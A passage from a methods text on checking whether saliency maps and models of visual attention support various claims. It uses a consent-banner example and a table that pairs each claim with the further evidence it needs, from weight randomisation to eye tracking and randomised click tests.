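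Researchers could run the same count for an edge map and a centre-weighted map to see whether the model improves on these simple alternatives. Comparing one half of the viewers with the other would show how much agreement is possible. Researchers could also swap the positions of "accept" and "reject" for half the viewers. If the model's scores follow the position while people's gaze follows the colour, the model is overrating position.

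Where people look also depends on their task. Someone asked to look at a screenshot may scan the whole page, while a visitor trying to read an article may search for the quickest way to close the banner. A study of real visitors' attention should give its participants a similar goal. People can still look at a button without choosing it, so a claim that a design changes their decisions needs data on clicks.

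### The extra check each claim needs

The reversal rate and the average lead are enough for a claim about how a model ranks two regions in near-identical copies of one image. Other claims need more evidence:

| Claim | Extra check |
|---|---|
| The map reflects what the classifier learned | Randomise the weights, retrain on shuffled labels and compare the map with an edge map |
| This classifier relies more on region A than on region B | Cover A and B separately and together, with at least two kinds of replacement, and measure the class score |
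| Region A is better evidence for the class in general | Repeat the ranking with networks trained from different random starts and on different samples of data |
| No change below a certain size can reverse the ranking | Use a certificate for that type of change, or test every possible version |
| People look at region A more than at region B | Track viewers' eyes on the same kind of image, with a realistic task |
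| The design makes people choose A | Show different versions to randomly assigned visitors and compare their clicks |
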